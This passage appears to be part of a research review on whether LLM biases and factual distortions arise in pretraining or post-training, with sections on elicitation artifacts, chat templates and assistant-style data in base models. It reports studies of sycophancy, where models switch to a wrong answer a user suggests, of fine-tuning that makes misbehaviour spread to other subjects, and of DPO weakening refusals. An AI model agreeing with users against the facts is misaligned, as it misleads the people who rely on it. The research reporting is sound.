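Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. Here it varied with the base model, and changing the dataset made almost no difference. Loss aversion, which means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, varied with the dataset. So a general finding that biases come mostly from pretraining doesn't establish the source of any particular bias.

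The repeated seeds tested whether chance could explain the results. Some scores varied widely. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 differed only in seed, but they scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27 for status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Averages were more stable, and they correlated at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5 with the scores of the developers' own post-trained models. Developers usually release just one training run, so in ordinary comparisons of base and post-trained models, even the direction of P − B on a single question could depend on the seed.

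Cross-tuning supports a causal claim because the researchers chose which base model received which dataset. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 and OLMo trained on Flan share a base, so apart from chance, only the data can explain a consistent difference between them. Likewise, only the base can explain a consistent difference between OLMo and T5 trained on the same data. Comparing a single base model with its post-trained version can't separate the two effects this way, since it involves only one base and one course of training.

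Besides their pretraining text, OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size, either of which might affect a bias. Itzhak and colleagues partly addressed this with six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which are closer to each other in design. These models also grouped better by base model than by instruction dataset. To save computing power in the main experiment, the researchers trained a limited set of added parameters instead of the whole model and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

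The main experiment also tested only supervised fine-tuning, without the preference optimization that could push an answer from 50% to nearly 100%. A developer who used both might override the base model more thoroughly than these experiments suggest.

In the study, OLMo scored 28.6% and T5 scored 23.0% before fine-tuning on MMLU, a four-option exam covering many academic subjects, where guessing gives 25%. After fine-tuning on either dataset, both models scored between 46% and 51%. Fine-tuning probably brought out knowledge that the base models had but could not use in the exam's format. It's less likely that two such different datasets each taught the models the same amount of law, medicine and history.

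### Tracing answers back to open training data

If distortion comes from pretraining, the same slant should be visible in the pretraining text. Researchers can check this only for the few models whose developers publish that text. *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) checks it for gender and occupation in OLMo 7B, whose pretraining corpus, Dolma, is public.

The researchers retrieved up to 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations. They counted words for women and men, such as "she" and "him", in sentences that mentioned the occupation. They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write about each occupation, using prompts such as "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...", and collected more than three million responses. They counted a response as being about a woman or a man only if all its gendered words matched that gender.

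Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words in Dolma, and women were less common in the text than in Bureau of Labor Statistics data on the US workforce. The base model closely followed the corpus's gender imbalance and exaggerated it. The scores below measure distance from an even split, where 0 means equal numbers of women and men and 0.5 means only one gender.

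| Occupations | Dolma | Base model | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Healthcare support | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The first two columns support the pretraining view well. The base model's slant was already in its training text, and training on that text made the slant stronger. In the terms used earlier, B − t was far from zero, in the direction one would predict from the corpus.

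The last two columns are harder to explain on this view. Post-training greatly weakened the link with Dolma, and the final model over-represented women in most occupations. Its average score is the same as Dolma's, but the score ignores direction, and the two imbalances are quite different. The post-training data is a plausible cause of the change. Gendered words in the SFT data were 61% male and 39% female, which is more balanced than in Dolma. In the preference data, the preferred answers were also less skewed towards men than the rejected ones.

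This looks like the invented case in which post-training corrects an error inherited from pretraining, except that the final model often overcorrected. But some of the shift may come from the prompts, because the base model received unfinished sentences while the post-trained models received questions. Also, a story about a female engineer is not a claim about how many engineers are women, so the model could write such stories half the time and still give the right percentage when asked.

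Olmo 3's political opinions stayed much closer to the pretraining data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled documents from each training stage and used two language models to label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Olmo 3 training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
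| Midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents were more common at every stage of training. The post-training data contained less political material, but that material was much more one-sided. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. The samples left out material on code and mathematics.

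To compare the training data with the models' answers, the researchers used 239 policy statements from European websites that match voters with parties. They varied the wording and the instructions and collected 2,160 answers per statement at each checkpoint. They averaged the answers into a position on each of eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment, and did the same for the training documents.

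The base model's positions correlated at 0.92 with those in its pretraining data. After SFT, the model's positions correlated at 0.96 with those in the SFT data, and after DPO, at 0.93 with those in the DPO data. Every checkpoint leaned in the same direction on the issues, although the base model's lean was weaker and not statistically significant on two issues. This complicates the results of Faulborn and colleagues, whose base models scored around zero. Those models may have a weak lean, but separating it from noise could take thousands of answers.

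The correlations don't show which stage caused the final opinions. Each is based on only eight issues, and the four pretraining corpora in the study correlated with one another at an average of 0.96, so a model's positions would probably also match a corpus it wasn't trained on. The pretraining and post-training data also leaned the same way, so both could have pushed the model toward its final opinions. The researchers describe the link as an association, not a causal effect.

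In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025) studied post-trained models' answers about 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. They retrieved relevant documents from Dolma, had a language model rate how far each supported the court's decision, and compared the ratings with the models' answers. The answers of the two OLMo versions correlated with the Dolma ratings at 0.57 and 0.63, but not significantly with the opinions of surveyed Americans. Most of the other models' answers also correlated with the Dolma ratings, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data is secret. This fits the idea that models absorb the balance of opinion on the web, but a match with Dolma isn't evidence that a model's answers came from Dolma in particular.

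Corpus tracing can therefore identify possible sources of a slant, but to establish the cause, researchers have to change the pretraining data and retrain the model.

### When the same post-training has different effects

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, changed only the end of pretraining. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, a small model, after about 49 billion tokens of training and made six copies. They then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source. Two sources were web text filtered in different ways. The others were discussions of how AI should behave, safety material (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts), mathematics, and synthetic educational text.

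All six branches then received identical SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they performed nearly the same on tests of refusal, instruction following and general ability.

The branches' refusal rates then diverged under the same DPO training, which rewarded helpful answers. Every branch refused fewer harmful requests afterward, but the size of the drop depended on the branch's final pretraining data. The table shows refusal rates for the safety branch and one of the web branches, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The final rates are the starting rates minus the reported drops.

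| Last 500 million tokens | Refusal after SFT | Refusal after DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | −32.2 pp |
| Safety material | 88.2% | 64.2% | −24.0 pp |

The safety branch started slightly lower and finished about 7 points higher. On one of the three sets, the web branch lost 51.9 points and the safety branch lost 35.7. After DPO, four of the other five branches refused significantly less than the safety branch, all except the one trained on synthetic educational text. The discussions of AI behavior gave no consistent protection, although they contained more explicit refusals than the safety material did, so copying refusal phrases is unlikely to explain the result.

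The order of the material also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety material and web text in opposite orders. DPO reduced refusal by 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three sets when the safety material came last, and by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points when it came first. The safety branch also lost less refusal than the web branch when they replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on arithmetic. Both branches learned the arithmetic equally well, but refusal fell by 6.1 points in the safety branch and 16.9 in the web branch.

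It is unclear how far this applies to full-sized models. The effect shrank as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller share of training. The safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion, and only about 0.5 after 4 trillion. But developers often make the last stage much larger. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens after up to 5.9 trillion, or about 1.7%, which is more than the 1% that had a clear effect in the small model. That model had only one billion parameters, so a large one might react differently, but the share alone doesn't rule out a similar effect.

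The experiment shows an interaction, meaning that the effect of one stage depends on another. Refusal fell by 25.3 points from the web branch after SFT to the safety branch after DPO. Replacing web text with safety material lowered refusal by 1.3 points before DPO, and DPO lowered it by 32.2 points in the web branch. Those effects add up to 33.5 points, 8.2 more than the actual fall. The 8.2-point difference can't be attributed to either stage alone, because it arises only when the model is trained on the safety material last and then goes through DPO.

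The same problem affects attempts to divide a factual error between pretraining and post-training. In invented case A, the true figure was 88%, the base model answered 80%, and post-training lowered the answer to 70%, an error of 18 points. Suppose a different base model answered 88%, and the same post-training would lower its answer only to 86%. Skipping post-training would reduce the original error to 8 points, so post-training seems responsible for 10. Replacing the base model would reduce the error to 2 points, so the base model seems responsible for 16. These shares add up to 26 points, which is more than the whole error.

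Each calculation estimates the effect of changing one stage of training and keeping the other. The results need not add up to 100% of the error, since either change could prevent some of the same damage. The equation P − t = (B − t) + (P − B) still holds, but it splits the error according to when it appeared. P − B is the effect of one course of post-training on one base model, and the same post-training might have shifted another base model by a different amount or in the opposite direction.

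Zhao and colleagues found such a reversal in their mathematics models. After pretraining, two of the models answered in a similar mix of formats, although one had been trained on twice as much of one collection of solved problems. After the same reinforcement learning, they settled on opposite formats, and the model trained on more of that collection was less accurate. So base models whose answers look alike can respond differently to the same post-training.

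How much pretraining data affects the results of fine-tuning may also depend on how well the model has learned the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) trained models on artificial data and then fine-tuned them to misbehave on one narrow subject. On the easiest task, the misbehavior spread to other subjects 15–18% of the time, regardless of the share of bad answers in the pretraining data. On the hardest task, raising that share from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread, from about 7% to 15%. If factual questions work similarly, pretraining would most influence later shifts in the model's answers about obscure statistics it has barely learned.

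## The case that the comparison measures how the question is asked

To work out how much of a distortion comes from pretraining and how much from post-training, researchers must measure both models' answers fairly. This is hard because a question with lettered options suits an assistant but is an odd text for a base model to continue. On the sceptical view, much of the measured difference comes from elicitation (the prompt format and the scoring rule) and could shrink or reverse if researchers asked differently.

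Suppose elicitation adds an error *e*<sub>B</sub> to the base model's answer and *e*<sub>P</sub> to the post-trained model's. The measured shift is then

(P + e<sub>P</sub>) − (B + e<sub>B</sub>) = (P − B) + (e<sub>P</sub> − e<sub>B</sub>).

If the error is the same for both models, it cancels out in the comparison, so the sceptical case depends on whether common methods distort the two models' answers by different amounts.

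### The preference for the option labelled A

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey to 43 models. The questions covered topics such as sex, income and health insurance. The models, all now old, ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and included both base and post-trained versions of several. The paper scored answers as OpinionQA did, by the probability of each option's letter, and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

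The first test looked at how evenly the answers were spread. People split almost equally when asked their sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model that responded to the content of these questions should therefore give much more lopsided answers to the second. The base models' answers were about equally lopsided on both, and how lopsided they were depended mainly on the model's size.

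Much of the lopsidedness came from a preference for whichever option carried the letter A. For a question with *k* options, the researchers averaged the probability of A over different orders of the answers and defined

A-bias = (average probability of A) − 1/k.

A model without the preference would score zero. Every model scored well above zero, and the preference was especially strong in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The preference was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

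The researchers suspected that small models favor A because English sentences often begin with it. When they relabelled option B as I, an even more common opening, the small models favored I instead. Using letters such as R, S and N weakened the preference for particular letters but strengthened that for particular positions in the list, so relabelling the options does not remove the bias.

Averaging over answer orders works better. In an invented example with two options, a survey asks whether a person has given birth in the past year, and the table shows how averaging affects the probability of "yes".

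| | "Yes" is option A | "No" is option A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 34% | 52% |
| Post-trained model | 53% | 47% | 50% |
| Apparent shift | −17 pp | +13 pp | −2 pp |

The base model gives option A 70% in one order and 66% in the other, so its A-bias is 18 points. The post-trained model's A-bias is only 3 points. A researcher who listed "yes" first would report that post-training lowered the probability of "yes" by 17 points, and one who listed "no" first would report a rise of 13. Averaged over both orders, the probability fell by only 2 points. If both models had an A-bias of 18 points, either order alone would have shown this 2-point drop, although each model's answer would still have been off by 18 points.

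For most questions, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged the models' answers over every possible order of the options. After this adjustment, the answers from base models of every size were almost perfectly even across the options on every question, much as they would be if chosen at random.

If a base model can't handle a question's format, its answer may not reflect what it learned, which is a serious problem for any attempt to locate a factual error. Suppose men make up 88% of an occupation, and the base model answers 50% because of the format, while the post-trained model answers 80%. The 50% reveals nothing about what the base model learned about the occupation, yet the comparison would appear to show a pretraining error of −38 percentage points that post-training mostly corrected.

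Averaging can also hide a real preference. Suppose the content of a question alone would lead a model to answer "yes" 73% of the time, but a strong bias toward option A multiplies that option's odds by about 150. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 99.8% when it is option A and 1.8% when it is option B, which averages to 51%. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the 73%. This effect could explain some of the smallest models' apparent randomness, but it is less likely to explain the largest base models' results, because their answers were often close to 50/50 before any adjustment.

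The researchers also repeated the work on open models with eight other prompts, including an interview, a chat-style prompt and a statement that the question came from the American Community Survey. The results barely changed. But all eight prompts still listed answer options, so the results do not show that base models would answer at random if they could write a figure in a sentence.

### Why base models seemed to represent certain groups

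A model that spreads its answers evenly across the options will appear closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern for nearly all the models and surveys they checked, including the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. In those polls, people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics give the most even answers among the income, ideology and religion groups. They are also the groups that base models had appeared to represent best. People over 65 and widowed people give the least even answers in their categories, and the OpinionQA study had found that models represented them poorly.

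So the apparent agreement between base models and moderates with low incomes is probably very weak evidence about the pretraining text. It also can't serve as a baseline for measuring a political shift during post-training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues go further and suggest that the move towards liberal, educated and wealthy groups after RLHF could be an artifact of the same biases.

But their own results show that post-training made the answers depend more on the content of the question. After adjustment, the post-trained models' answers varied much more from question to question than the base models' did. The answers did not consistently move closer to the census figures, although the gap seemed to shrink in the largest models. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census figures than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

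As with the Pew polls, distance from the survey results is not quite the same as factual error, because a model asked for "this person's sex" is not being asked what share of the population is female. Plečko and colleagues tested knowledge of population statistics more directly, and in every family the post-trained model scored at least as well as its base model. A sceptic could reply that the post-trained models may have been better at handling the questions without knowing more about the population.

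### Whether the political tilt survives shuffled options

The OpinionQA researchers had anticipated part of this criticism. When they shuffled the options, or added instructions to the prompt for 500 questions, the scores changed slightly but the ranking of models and groups stayed broadly the same.

Shuffling the options is a useful test because Pew's options usually run along a scale, so in the original order a preference for option A could look like a preference for one end of the scale. The next table, calculated from the study's scores, shows how much further agreement with very conservative people fell than agreement with liberals. A positive number means the later model tilted towards liberals.

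| Comparison | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| davinci to text-davinci-003 | 0.058 | 0.079 |
| davinci to text-davinci-001 | 0.016 | 0.054 |
| ada to text-ada-001 | 0.007 | 0.015 |
| text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| j1-grande to j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.029 | −0.010 |

The liberal tilt remains in all four OpenAI comparisons, which is evidence that option order alone did not produce it. Its size is much less certain. The tilt more than tripled in the comparison of davinci with text-davinci-001, and it halved in the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which had provided the best evidence about RLHF. The tilt in AI21's model reversed.

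The test was also weaker than a full adjustment. The researchers drew one random order of the options per question and used it for every model, so each answer could still depend on which option came first. Many of these effects should cancel over 1,498 questions, so the average direction is more credible than the answer to any single question. But a study of a particular arrest rate or occupation has only a few questions to average over.

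Post-trained models are sensitive to wording and format too. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared Llama 2 base models with their chat versions on altered survey questions. The chat models reacted less to most changes known to bias people, such as a leading question, but more to typos, which people tend to ignore. Both models' answers changed significantly in 29 settings. The chat model's answers changed more in 23 of these, and its changes were 81% larger on average. So researchers can't assume that elicitation error affects only the base model.

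These effects can be as large as the differences that researchers want to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five leading assistants of 2024. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data.

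### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Reading an answer from the probabilities of A, B and C assumes that the model would begin its reply with one of those letters. A post-trained model may be more likely to begin with "Sure" or "I". Suppose it gives A 0.6%, B 0.2%, C close to 0% and all other openings the remaining 99.2%. Rescaling the three letters' probabilities to add up to 100% gives about 75% for A and 25% for B, although the model would almost never begin with either.

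In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of score disagrees with what a model writes. They gave six post-trained Llama 2 and Mistral models 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA, each with its options in ten different orders. They took the most probable letter as the first-token answer, then used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the written reply. The two answers disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest.

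Refusals explained many of the disagreements. The smallest Llama 2 chat model refused to answer 51.4% of the questions in its written responses, even though its token probabilities could still point to an option. This may be why OpinionQA, which used only probabilities, found so few refusals in post-trained models. But many disagreements had nothing to do with refusal. Stricter instructions, such as asking the model to start its answer with a single letter, reduced the disagreement for most models but did not remove it.

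The same problem affects questions with correct answers. On the MMLU exam, the smallest Llama 2 chat model scored 41.0% when the researchers read its written replies, but 34.9% when they used first-token probabilities. Researchers who relied on the lower score could conclude that post-training had removed knowledge that the model could still express. The gap was much smaller for the largest Llama 2 model (55.6% against 53.9%), so the error may also be smaller in newer models that follow instructions well.

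In five of the six models, written answers were also more stable when the order of the options changed. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable under a wider range of prompt changes, except in a model whose first-token and written answers already agreed.

First-token probabilities can exaggerate how far post-training has narrowed a model's answers. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B on school mathematics. The post-trained model gave one first token a probability of 99.5%, while the base model spread its probability more widely. The researchers then forced each model to begin with less likely tokens. The post-trained model's accuracy barely changed, so its strong preference for one first token had little to do with whether its solution was right. The base model's accuracy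 fell from 70% with its most likely first token to 55% with its twentieth most likely.

This does not explain the concentration in OpinionQA, where text-davinci-003 put nearly all its probability on the letter of one option. Researchers should still check what the first token represents before they treat concentration as a change of belief.

### Ways to ask both models the same question

Worked examples, often called few-shot examples, are a common way to show a base model what kind of answer to give. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tested how well models apply written criteria, placing the same six solved examples before every question for both base and post-trained models. The examples covered three simple rules unrelated to the test, with one case that met each rule and one that did not. The researchers also ran the post-trained models in their normal chat format,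 but used the shared-format results to compare them with the base models. In the shared format, the post-trained model with 32 billion parameters did worse than its base model.

Examples in a prompt can influence a model's answer as well as its format. Wang and colleagues tried a template from OpinionQA that shows a dummy question followed by "Answer: C". With this template, the largest Llama 2 chat model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when a strict instruction replaced the example. Its written answers were spread more evenly. Balancing the examples reduces this risk, but is harder when the answers are percentages. Three examples with answers near 50% could pull an estimate of 88% towards the middle, and the effect might be stronger in one model than in the other.

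Text continuation uses neither instructions nor examples. Merrill and colleagues used it for their epidemic forecasts, with the same sampling settings for base and post-trained models. They chose it because base models do not reliably follow chat templates or produce the structured forecasts that the rest of the study required. A researcher studying occupations could end a prompt with "The percentage of engineers who are women is" and record the figure that follows.

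Continuation favors the base model, which was trained on exactly this task, and puts the post-trained model in a situation its developers did not prepare it for. The unfamiliar format might therefore have caused the poor forecasts, but the control series are evidence against that. On steady linear growth, the larger post-trained model had the same typical error as its base model, 5.77, and the smaller one's error was only 20% higher than its base model's. Both post-trained models could evidently continue a row of numbers in plain text, so the format alone does not explain why their epidemic forecasts were so poor. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether the damage would be as large in the structured format.

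Another option is to give both models the same plain-text prompt with an ordinary question. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) used this approach to test how well the preferences of Qwen2.5 models matched a reference ranking, then repeated the test with Qwen's chat template. The post-trained model matched the ranking better at every model size in both formats. Its lead was much larger with the template at two of the sizes, so the format affected the magnitude of the result but not its direction.

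A comparison can also use the same wording for both models but put it inside a chat template for only one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied models that agree with a wrong answer stated in the prompt. The base model received plain text, and the post-trained model received the same wording inside its chat template. Some components deep in the network that help retrieve the answer had almost the same effect in both models. Earlier components that carry the stated opinion were more than twice as strong after post-training. The template could account for part of that difference.

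Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, measured the effect of the template separately. Eight matched pairs of small open models answered prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" Another model judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer about being an AI or a claim to have feelings or experiences.

| Answers containing | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, chat template |
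|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| A claim of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The usual comparison is between the first and last columns. Disclaimers rose by 41 points between them, 24 when the weights changed and 17 when the researcher added the template. Claims of experience fell by 4.5 points, but post-training raised them by 9.5 points in plain text before the template lowered them by 14. Someone who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that the change in weights reduced claims of experience.

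This is the clearest support for the sceptical view, but the study concerns how models describe themselves, and both kinds of answer were nearly absent on ordinary factual prompts. It also didn't test base models with the chat template, so it can't show whether the template would have changed their answers too.

Using the chat template for both models often fails to fill that gap, because templates contain special markers that a model may first learn to use in post-training. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The researchers switched it to plain text, kept the template for the post-trained model, and acknowledged that their comparison therefore mixed the effects of training and template.

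*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) found a base model whose internal representations of two chat markers were all zeros, so it could not interpret them. The researchers added another model's post-training changes to this base and tested the result on 20 instruction-following prompts. With the template that the base model could not read, the combined model scored 17.9, and 12 of its 20 replies got stuck in repetition. With a readable format, it scored 60.8 and only one reply got stuck. The weights were the same both times, so the prompt format alone accounted for the 43-point difference. Some base models can read their family's template, especially if pretraining included instruction data, but researchers need to check this for each model.

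The last method avoids asking the models to write anything. Researchers choose a fixed set of answers and calculate how probable each model finds them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) did this for the base versions and two post-trained variants of three small models, using existing prompts and responses. For a response of *n* tokens, the score is

(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2) + ... + log p(token n)],

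where each probability takes the prompt and the preceding tokens into account. Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from scoring worse merely because they are long.

Applied to facts, the method could compare "About 88% of these workers are men" with "About 70% of these workers are men". A chat model might score both sentences as unlikely because it normally writes longer replies. Subtracting one score from the other removes this effect of style. Comparing the difference in the base model with the difference in the post-trained model then shows whether post-training made the softer figure relatively more likely. Refusals and opening phrases do not affect the scores. But the result depends on which figures the researcher includes, and a model could score the true sentence higher and still refuse to write it for a user.

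### A matched control that changed one of two conclusions

A study of refusal shows how a fairer comparison can change a result. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined 18 matched pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They measured how much each layer increased the probability of words that begin a refusal relative to words that begin a helpful answer. They then subtracted the effect on harmless requests from the effect on harmful ones to isolate the refusal signal specific to harmful requests.

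In the main comparison, the researchers measured the post-trained models with their chat templates, just before the answer began, and the base models without a template, at the end of the prompt. The study concluded that post-training strengthened the refusal signal in all 18 pairs in the MLPs, components that process each token's representation within a layer. Post-training also appeared to concentrate this signal in the last quarter of the network, where the median share of the positive signal rose from 23% to 64%.

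Weng and colleagues then ran a stricter test on six pairs. Both models in each pair received the same plain text, with a user label before the request and an assistant label after it. The researchers confirmed that the token sequences were identical and took both measurements at the final colon.

| Matched pair | Signal, base | Signal, post-trained | Late share, base | Late share, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
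| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 33% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | 20% | 15% |

The stronger signal remained in all six pairs, so the template can't be its only cause, but the move towards the last layers remained in only two. The original measurement of that move could still be right, because people normally use post-trained models with a template, and the signal may well concentrate in the last layers in everyday use. But the move seems to depend on the template as well as the weights, which the first comparison could not have shown.

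The matched input may still suit the post-trained model better, because its plain-text labels resemble a chat, and the control covered only one prompt format. Still, the control separated a result that did not depend on the template from one that did, using models the researchers already had.

### Running both models in both formats

No single prompt is neutral, because text-continuation prompts suit the base model and chat prompts suit the post-trained model. A better approach is to ask both models the same questions, for example about official statistics, in both styles and report how much the result varies.

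1. Confirm that the two models are a matched pair, and choose questions with known answers. Include some dull questions of the same form, such as the share of households with a dishwasher, to check that each model can use each format.
2. Ask each model to complete a sentence with a percentage, then to answer a plain-text dialogue that asks for the same figure. Give both models exactly the same tokens.
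3. Also run the post-trained model with its official chat template, since that is what users see. Run the base model with it only if the model can read the markers.
4. Repeat each question with several wordings. If there are options, use every order or at least reverse them.
5. Record the written figure, the spread of repeated answers and the number of refusals separately.
6. Calculate P − B within each shared format, and report every result with the range between them.

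In an invented case, the true figure is 88%.

| Format | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both complete a sentence | 84% | 81% | −3 pp |
| Both answer a plain-text dialogue | 75% | 80% | +5 pp |
| Base completes a sentence, post-trained model uses its chat template | 84% | 78% | −6 pp |

Many researchers would make the comparison in the last row, since it uses each model in its most natural format. That comparison suggests that post-training added 6 points of error. The two matched rows show shifts in opposite directions, so a researcher could report at most a shift somewhere between −3 and +5 points. If the matched shifts had instead been −12 and −9, and the dull questions had shown almost no shift in either format, the sceptical explanation would be hard to defend for that question.

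## Whether base models are free of safety training

Even a well-matched prompt can't isolate the effect of post-training if the base model has already learned to answer like a cautious assistant, because *B* then includes part of the effect that *P* − *B* is meant to measure. The comparison assumes that a base model reflects only text that people wrote for one another. That was nearly true of GPT-3 in 2020, but it isn't true of several base models that researchers now use, according to the models' developers.

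Assistant-style answers and safety judgments can reach a base model in three ways. Web crawls pick up text that chatbots wrote. Developers add synthetic text and instruction data on purpose, often near the end of pretraining. Some developers also filter or rewrite the pretraining text to make it safer.

### Chatbot text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the share of web pages containing AI-written or AI-edited text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train models on. They used two AI detectors and corrected for their error rates. The share was near zero before 2022 and about 24% by August 2026. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that, which implies a share of roughly 11% at the start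 of 2025.

These figures don't measure how much chatbot text a given model learned from, because developers discard much of what they crawl. A page that someone polished with a chatbot also doesn't necessarily contain a softened statistic. The share was much lower on .gov and .edu sites, where many official statistics appear, than on .com sites.

At least one developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, has reported this problem in its own data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) states that some web pages in the pretraining data of DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that it used only plain web pages and e-books for that model and added no synthetic data. A developer can therefore add no synthetic data and still train its base model on answers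 from another company's assistant.

### Synthetic and instruction data added on purpose

Olmo 3's second pretraining stage, midtraining on 100 billion tokens, shows how much assistant-style material a developer may deliberately add. The table groups the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list.

| Material in the midtraining mix | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Synthetic mathematics and Python code | 29.2 billion |
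| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion |
| Written-out reasoning from other models | 8.3 billion |
| Instruction data | 6.1 billion |
| Web pages, scientific PDFs and other code | 42.4 billion |

The developers label the first four groups, more than half of the mix, as synthetic. The instruction data includes 1.1 billion tokens from the SFT set of Tülu 3. That set contains refusals of harmful requests, so the Olmo 3 base model was probably trained on some. Ettinger and colleagues say they included instruction and reasoning data to prepare the model for post-training.

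They also removed the markers that separate the turns of a chat. When they left the markers in, a test model kept printing them, and its score on school mathematics fell from 49% to 0%. The finished base model therefore shows no obvious sign that it was trained on chat data.

The selection of ordinary web pages can also favor assistant-like writing. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to rate the quality of web pages, and its examples of good text included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They repeated the highest-rated pages up to seven times in the training data. A human-written page may therefore count for more in training because it reads like a chatbot's answer.

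Alibaba's Qwen team used its earlier assistants even more directly. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team used post-trained Qwen2 models to score and filter the pretraining data, and to sort it by subject so that it could rebalance the mix. The team also had Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the largest of those assistants, write new pretraining text on mathematics, code and general knowledge, and filtered the results with reward models.

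General knowledge matters most here. If Qwen2-72B-Instruct tended to soften some figure, the softened version could have entered the Qwen2.5 base models' training text. The reward models could have reinforced this if they resembled the one used in Qwen2.5's post-training, which rewards harmlessness and "debiasing" as well as truthfulness. Neither possibility is established, but the Qwen2.5 base models are clearly not a record of what people wrote on the web.

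The base version of Qwen2.5 7B behaves unusually. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested matched pairs of base and post-trained models from five families on exam questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. They counted how often a model that could answer correctly switched to the suggested answer.

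| Family | Switches, base | Switches, post-trained | Base as share of post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 | 1.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 | 1.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 | 152% |

The comparison suggests that post-training created nearly all of the weakness in four families but reduced it in Qwen. Gupta and colleagues point to the assistant-made pretraining data as a possible reason, but they can't test this by comparing finished checkpoints. OLMo 2's pretraining also included some instruction data, and its base model rarely switched, so such data doesn't always have this effect.

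### Base models that refuse

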